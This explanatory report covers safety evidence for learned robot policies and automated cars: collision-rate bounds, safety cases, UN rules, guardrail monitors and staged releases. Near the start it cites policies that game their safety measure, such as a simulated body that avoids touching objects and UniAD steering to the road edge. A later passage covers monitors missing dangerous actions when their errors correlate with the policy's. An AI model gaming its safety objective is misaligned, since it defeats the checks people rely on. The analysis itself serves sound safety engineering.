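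As noted earlier, a policy trained on the safety measure itself can learn the measure rather than the property it stands for. In Abuelsamen's example, a simulated body rewarded for copying human movements earns the highest reward by never touching the object, since contact disturbs the movement. UniAD's extra step similarly reduced collisions with vehicles by steering towards the edge of the road.

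Replacing the scenes for every test would prevent much of this tuning, but Kusano and colleagues defend a fixed set. If an adaptive method chooses new scenes for each release, testers can't easily tell whether the car has changed or the test has become harder. With a fixed set they can compare releases, and even individual software changes during development.

A fixed set of scenes is useful for finding regressions. But the more often a team uses it to choose between changes, the less well its score predicts performance on unfamiliar scenes. To measure that performance, testers need scenes that the developers haven't seen, produced by the same procedure as the fixed set. Running the old and new versions of the model on the same unseen scenes keeps the comparison fair.

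### From no collisions to a limit on harm

A claim about harm in use needs far more episodes. If a robot completes N independent episodes without a collision, the upper bound on its collision rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For a robot that clears 20 tables an hour, this gives:

| Episodes without a collision | Upper bound per episode | Upper bound in working time |
|---|---|---|
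| 200 | 1.5% | One every 3.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | One every 167 hours |
| 60 million | 5 in 100 million | One every million hours |

The illustrative limit is one injury per million hours, and even 10,000 episodes without a collision can't rule out a rate 6,000 times as high. One collision in 200 episodes raises the upper bound on the collision rate from 1.5% to about 2.4%, which is weaker but not useless.

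Repeating a few tasks weakens the bound further. Suppose the 200 episodes come from 10 tasks, each repeated 20 times, and outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula used earlier for repeated layouts, they are worth only

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 30

independent episodes. The upper bound is then roughly 9.5%. Repeating each task 1,000 times would raise the equivalent number only to 33. Abuelsamen makes a similar point about unfamiliar objects and counts objects rather than repetitions. He calculates that a tester needs 93 objects to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points.

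This correction matters for conclusions about other tasks. The 1.5% bound still holds for the average collision rate on those ten tasks, but for any one of them, 20 episodes without a collision give a bound of about 14%.

Even 60 million collision-free episodes would not be enough if people had chosen the scenes without knowing how often they occur in use. The bound applies to the mix of scenes in the test, and without exposure frequencies a tester can't calculate the importance weights needed to convert it into a bound on the collision rate in use. Even when the frequencies are known, the bound can still be too high. Suppose people reach across the table in 1% of episodes, and the robot completes 10,000 independent episodes of this kind without a collision. Even if it never collided in the other 99%, the bound on its overall collision rate would be 3 in a million, 60 times the limit.

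Passing curated scenes that are harder than ordinary use doesn't show that a robot will be safe at home, because the robot may not always find ordinary scenes easier. Learned policies can fail in situations that look easy to people, and most of the automated-vehicle crashes mentioned earlier happened in unremarkable conditions. Waymo also uses other methods to look for failures in situations that its reference model would easily avoid.

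Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, made the same argument about automated cars. It concluded that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With that benchmark, the roughly 300 million death-free miles calculated earlier become about 275 million, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate near the benchmark to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, and about 96 people would die.

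In Automotive Fleet's *new testing methods urged for self driving cars*, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety. A car five times as deadly as the benchmark would have a 58% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

Testing looks less impractical for the table-clearing robot. If 100,000 homes each used one for an hour a day, they would reach 60 million episodes in a month. But the robot would already be on the market by then, and the developer would have to restart the count if it changed the policy during that month.

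### Using evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of episodes needed by using earlier evidence. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible collision rates, and updates it with the test results. If there are no collisions, the result depends heavily on the prior. After 200 collision-free episodes, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the collision rate, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when there is no earlier evidence, gives about 1%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, assuming a complete prior risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

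The paper instead uses conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only what it can defend, and the method chooses the prior that fits this statement and gives the lowest confidence in the result. In a simple case, the developer has confidence *c* that the injury rate is at most ε, which is below the limit θ. The least favourable prior puts probability *c* at exactly ε and the rest just above θ. After N episodes without an injury, the confidence that the robot meets the limit is

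*c*(1 − ε)ᴺ / [*c*(1 − ε)ᴺ + (1 − *c*)(1 − θ)ᴺ]

If the developer is already 90% confident that the table-clearing robot injures people at no more than a tenth of the permitted rate, about 17 million clean episodes make it 95% confident that the robot meets the limit. If it starts with only 50% confidence, it needs about 65 million, so the method doesn't reduce the testing required. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make testing automated vehicles feasible if developers are already fairly confident that the vehicles are reliable.

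Correlated episodes also complicate this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence can still approach certainty after isolated failures, but it takes more tests. One explanation is that a success right after a failure shows that outcomes don't simply repeat, whereas an unbroken run of successes could come from near-copies of the same episode. Several failures in a row require even more testing.

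The initial confidence has to come from evidence other than the curated scenes. In the 90% example, 200 clean episodes would raise the developer's confidence by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, even if they were a random sample of actual use. The other evidence could be a proof that the arm can't move fast enough to cause a particular injury, or the record of an earlier robot, though that record may not apply to a new policy. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that changing the learned part of a vehicle also changes the set of failures that its safety subsystem has to tolerate.

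## Combining test results into a release decision

By the time someone has to decide whether the table-clearing robot may go on sale, the developer has results from simulated episodes and a few hundred real ones, force measurements, failure calculations for the safety stop and some knowledge of people's homes. None of these alone can show that the robot meets the limit of one injurious contact per million hours, so the developer needs an argument that combines them.

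That argument, called a safety case, consists of claims about the robot, the evidence for each claim, the reasoning that connects them and the assumptions that reasoning depends on. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, sets out how to build a safety case for products that include machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI-specific risks in road vehicles and complements the two car standards described earlier, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends safety cases and scenario-based testing for robots too, though the company sells certification and so has an interest in that advice.

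### A safety case for the table-clearing robot

The top claim is the injury limit, for one version of the robot, in homes that fit the written description. Several smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely moves the arm into a person | Scenario tests, weighted by exposure and checked against real episodes | The scenarios include everything that families do |
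| The safety stop catches most of these movements | Component failure rates; timed stops with dummy hands | The scanner detects a toddler's hand as well as a dummy's |
| Most of the remaining contacts are harmless | Hardware tests of force and pressure | The gripper isn't holding anything sharp or hot |
| The robot declines unsuitable tasks | Refusal tests, including requests made mid-task | Users ask for the kinds of thing that testers thought of |
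| Homes match the written description | A study with a remotely operated robot, then field data | Families behave the same way when the robot works alone |

The first three claims combine by multiplication:

injuries per hour = *h* × *s* × *i*

*h* is the number of times per hour that the policy moves the arm into a person's way, *s* is the share of those movements that the stop misses, and *i* is the share of the resulting contacts that injure someone. If the policy moves the arm into a person's way once every 100 hours, the stop misses 1% of those movements, and 1% of contacts cause injury, the robot just meets the limit.

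Splitting the claim makes it much easier to test. A developer could support all three claimed rates together, with 95% confidence, by running the robot for about 410 hours without it moving into anyone's way, then completing 410 stop trials without a miss and 410 contact trials without a harmful force. The 410 hours amount to about 8,200 episodes, whereas testing the injury rate directly would take 60 million. The robot has to be considerably better than the claimed rates to pass, because a robot that only just met them would almost certainly fail at least one test.

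The drawback is that *s* and *i* must describe the dangerous movements the policy actually makes. Suppose a tenth of those movements are towards toddlers, whose hands are low and easily hurt. If the scanner misses half of these and a fifth of the resulting contacts cause injury, toddlers alone suffer one injury every 10,000 hours, 100 times the limit. Trials with an adult-sized dummy at table height would not reveal this. If the policy makes no dangerous movements in 410 hours, testers have to provoke some, for example by having an operator steer the arm towards the dummy from many directions.

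### The UN rules on automated driving

Governments have made the safety case central to the approval of automated cars. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and the related UN Regulation No. 185, which fit different legal systems. As Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, authorities in the European Union approve a vehicle before it can be sold, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own.

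Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The technical regulation applies in a country only once that country has put it into national law, and Sidley considers the United States very unlikely to do so.

Both require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of audited procedures for handling risk from development until the last vehicle leaves the road. The manufacturer must test in simulation, on tracks and in real traffic, and show that its simulator is credible. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, notes that no single method is sufficient. The safety case must then show that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report safety-related incidents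 and store data that investigators can use.

UNECE's regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) set few fixed pass marks. The January draft required that the driving system "shall not cause a collision", but according to Sidley it contained no quantitative performance requirements. In session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods. This makes sense because the rules cover both motorway lorries and city taxis, and one set of test scenes could not suit both. Manufacturers would also be tempted to tune their software to a published set of scenes.

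A drawback of safety cases is that much depends on who reads them. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that safety cases could become unreviewed statements by manufacturers about themselves, and asked for independent assessment. This criticism seems right, because a manufacturer chooses its own scenarios, simulator and assumptions, and will rarely look for the evidence most likely to delay its product.

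Guidance on the rules covers some of what they leave out. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's documents, describes a European Commission proposal to judge test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, because none is enough alone. Another proposal would let assessors choose their own confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. The Commission also proposed that the guidance on testing fallback responses drop its statistical methods for choosing sample sizes, while encouraging manufacturers to justify their number of participants in a different kind of test. An assessor may therefore receive a careful calculation to support one claim and a verbal justification for another.

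GlobalAutoRegs summarises a Japanese paper from October 2026 on cars in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The paper lists concerns that engineers can't see how such a model decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour and struggle to find the cause of an accident. All three apply to VLAs. They would also make it hard to meet a proposal from the standards body SAE that manufacturers explain the root cause of every collision during approval testing and show that they have fixed any cause the driving system was responsible for. For a VLA, matched runs that change one condition at a time are probably the best available substitute for tracing a fault through the software.

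### Testing the model or limiting what it can do

Even if nobody can explain a model's decisions, a developer can surround it with safeguards that engineers understand. Researchers disagree about how much of the safety case should depend on these safeguards and how much on tests of the model.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training alone is inadequate. Such training improves a model's usual behaviour, but if the model makes a bad decision in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops the robot from acting on it. Real catastrophes are also scarce in training data. A conventional collision filter can keep the arm away from a person, but it can't detect when handing over a knife is dangerous.

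One proposed guardrail is a separate system that monitors the robot's perception, plans and movements and can intervene at two points. A decision gate rejects unsuitable plans and can ask the user what they meant, and an action gate alters or blocks movement commands just before they reach the motors. The foundation model cannot bypass either gate. Ideally, the guardrail shares no parameters or training objectives with the model, and as little training data as possible, so that engineers can check and update it independently.

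In one of their examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. Their guardrail increases the minimum distance between the arm and the child from 0.3 to 1 metre, slows the arm and sends it to a counter further away. It rejects the plan only if the action gate can't maintain that distance. A simple rule against hot objects near children would instead stop the robot with the pan still in its gripper.

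This is a position paper with a hypothetical example, so it shows how such a guardrail might work but not how well it would work. The robot in the example also has a planner that writes out what the robot will do next. Many VLAs output only movements, so a monitor would have to infer from a few centimetres of motion that the arm is about to offer someone a knife.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. A monitor that can recognize hazards involving hot pans or children will probably be a foundation model itself, so it will be slow, and it may share training data with the model it checks. Suppose the policy chooses a dangerous action once in 1,000 episodes and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions in a general test. If their mistakes were independent, one dangerous action would get through in 100,000 episodes. But if both models misread the same images, the monitor might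 miss half of the policy's dangerous actions, and one would get through in 2,000 episodes. Testers should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate on episodes in which the policy chose a dangerous action.

How much a safeguard can do depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | What a separate safeguard can do | What else the safety case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone | Limit speed and force; stop when a person is close | Tests with small, low and partly hidden hands |
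| Hot tea spills on a guest | Limit tilt and acceleration | Scenario tests with full cups and sudden stops |
| The robot picks up the wrong object, such as medicine | Little, unless a monitor recognises the object | Tests of the model with similar-looking objects |
| A two-legged robot falls on someone after its power is cut | Nothing, because the safeguard causes the fall | Hardware tests of how it stops and falls |

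For blows and trapped fingers, the developer should rely mainly on the safeguards, because engineers can measure forces and stopping times directly and an update to the model doesn't change the strength of the motors. Most of the evidence about whether the robot handles the wrong object has to come from tests of the model. Some of these mistakes, such as throwing away someone's heart tablets, fall outside the top claim because they involve no injurious contact, so the developer needs a separate claim and limit for them.

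### Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, adapted from its safety system for automated cars, is one industrial version of the modular approach. Its computer has a "safety island", a processor with its own power supply, clock and connections that is physically isolated from the chips running the AI models, so a crash in the AI software should leave the safety program running. NVIDIA rates the island as capable of safety integrity level 3.

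NVIDIA also provides a design that uses cameras mounted around a workplace. Learned vision software tracks people and vehicles, and a second program combines the views and discards reports that arrive too late. The safety island then uses a short list of rules to determine whether to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off its onboard safety functions.

An automated forklift inside a lorry trailer often detects the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. In NVIDIA's example, the system switches off the forklift's own safety functions while it is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. The safety functions come back on if someone walks in, or if a monitor detects that a light has failed or steam has covered a lens. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this concept.

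This design relies on the cameras to detect people while the forklift's scanner is muted, so the developer has to show that they do so reliably. Suppose the scanner misses one person in 10,000 and the cameras miss one in 1,000. A person who enters while the scanner is muted is then ten times as likely to go unnoticed as with the scanner alone, however reliable the safety island is. The developer also has to test whether the monitor for poor images recognises them, since it helps only if it does. A warehouse can keep people out of a marked area and fix cameras above it. In a home, few families would accept cameras over the dinner table, and the robot has to work there while people are present.

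NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that inspects whether other companies have integrated these parts correctly. An outside certification company then decides whether to certify the complete product. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is using Halos in its system for detecting people and has joined the laboratory. The laboratory's inspection could support the claim about the safety stop in the table above, but it wouldn't show how often a learned policy moves towards someone.

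### Rules for robots in late 2026

Robot makers have no counterpart to the UN driving rules. What they have is a mixture of machine-safety law, older standards and unfinished ones:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published | Sets requirements for safety functions but seems to have no specific test for a learned policy |
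| ISO 25785-1, industrial robots that balance actively | In preparation | Would cover walking humanoids in factories |
| China's six national humanoid standards | In force from 1 April 2027 | Minimum success rates and a common simulated test |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment of some learned safety components |

In Europe, manufacturers will have to comply with the regulation before the standards for doing so are complete. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), summarising a guide for industrial buyers, reported in September that none of the five relevant ISO texts had appeared when the guide was written. These included ISO 25785-1, which had no publication date, and a new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, which was awaiting final approval. Which standards apply depends on what the robot does, so the same humanoid may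 fall under different standards in a factory and in a hotel.

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This could include a learned person detector that triggers the stop, but probably not a policy that only clears tables alongside a conventional stop. Developers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep learned models out of the safety function, although the policy itself may then receive less outside scrutiny.

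China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a drafter of the standards describes five that set technical requirements and a sixth for a simulation platform where every company faces the same scenes and rules. A humanoid must grasp rigid objects at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones 85%. Its planning software must extract information with at least 95% accuracy. The newspaper calls 0.5 m/s a safety "red line" for speed near people, but also a recommended maximum.

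The drafter calls these figures a minimum, and they would be very low as safety limits. A robot that handled 100 rigid items an hour and only just met the 90% requirement would fail ten grasps an hour, about 1,000 times the failure rate in He and colleagues' example threshold for manipulation. The common simulator should make companies' claims easier to compare, although every company can tune its robots to it. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan for more standards by 2028, including some on testing and safety governance.

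### Releasing the robot in stages

Because standards are incomplete and exposure is uncertain, the developer shouldn't put the robot into 100,000 homes at once. The automotive engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) describes a staged process for automated vehicles. A regulator first approves the vehicle, then approves its use in a particular environment. Data from service later show whether the safety case's assumptions were correct.

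A similar plan for the table-clearing robot might look like this, if each home uses it for an hour a day:

| Stage | Working hours | Upper bound on the injury rate if nobody is hurt | Expected injuries if the true rate is 1 per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 homes for 50 days, with an operator watching | 1,000 | 1 per 330 hours | 0.1 |
| 500 homes for 60 days | 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 3 |
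| 10,000 homes for 30 days | 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 30 |
| 100,000 homes for 30 days | 3 million | 1 per million hours | 300 |

Suppose the safety case overlooked toddlers and the robot injures someone once every 10,000 hours on average. The 500-home stage would have a 95% chance of revealing this, with about three injuries expected. An immediate full release would cause ten injuries a day. Before each stage begins, the developer should set the rule for stopping it, because a team that has already sold the next 10,000 robots will have an incentive to dismiss an injury as a freak accident.

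A staged release still uses families as test subjects, so it helps to learn from near misses. In research that the European Commission presented to the UN group in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, two simple measures separated 1,402 recorded crashes from normal driving fairly well. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83%. A robot maker could track how close the arm comes to people and how often the stop activates, but it has no comparable set of recorded injuries to check whether these measures predict harm.

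Incident reports need an accompanying record of use because, as Consumer Reports points out, crash counts mean little without the miles driven. Consumer Reports also wants each report to state whether the car had left its operating domain, whether a relevant part had failed and whether someone was assisting remotely. For a home robot, the equivalent would be working hours, software version, the instruction given, who was nearby and what the gripper was holding. US regulators require crash reports for automated cars, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew a less demanding version of that requirement for three years. No comparable public count of injuries and working hours seems to exist for home robots, so a buyer can't yet compare two models' records.

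Driving also shows why a good average is not enough. Waymo reported that over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. It nevertheless recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses. A car that does this without hitting a child can still pass a collision-avoidance test, and such violations hardly affect injury statistics until a car hits a child. Waymo had already changed the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations afterward.

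### Retesting after an update

Consumer Reports argues that safety claims must stay valid as software and operating domains change, so the developer has to know which evidence each update invalidates.

A modular safety case makes it easier to see which evidence still holds after a change. If the developer fine-tunes the policy but doesn't change the hardware or the safety stop, the force measurements and component failure rates remain valid. Fine-tuning invalidates the refusal results, the list of triggering conditions, the comparison between simulated and real episodes, and the evidence about how often the policy moves into people's way. The stop's miss rate also needs at least a partial retest, because the new policy may approach people from directions the old one never used.

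Repeating the 410 hours in the example would take three robots most of a week, running day and night. A developer that releases an update every month could do this in a test flat, with simulation for the rarer scenarios. A developer that fine-tunes the policy separately for every customer could not repeat the tests each time, so it would have to restrict what customers may change or set lower speed and force limits for versions it hasn't tested.

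Some regulators would like to approve a developer's process instead of each model version. GlobalAutoRegs describes a Dutch proposal for an "AI management system", in which authorities would audit how a car company handles data, training, testing and changes, without having to reapprove every model update. This could work for small changes, provided the audited process includes a test that can block a release, since even a good process can produce a bad control policy.

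Responsibility is also unclear when one company trains the model and another builds the robot. A British paper to the same UN group discusses approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as regulators already do for lights and tyres. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for each type of vehicle, but the supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility could be hard to establish. A robot maker that buys a model should therefore obtain the right to see the model's test results, be told about every update and keep running the old version until it has tested the new one on its own robot arm.
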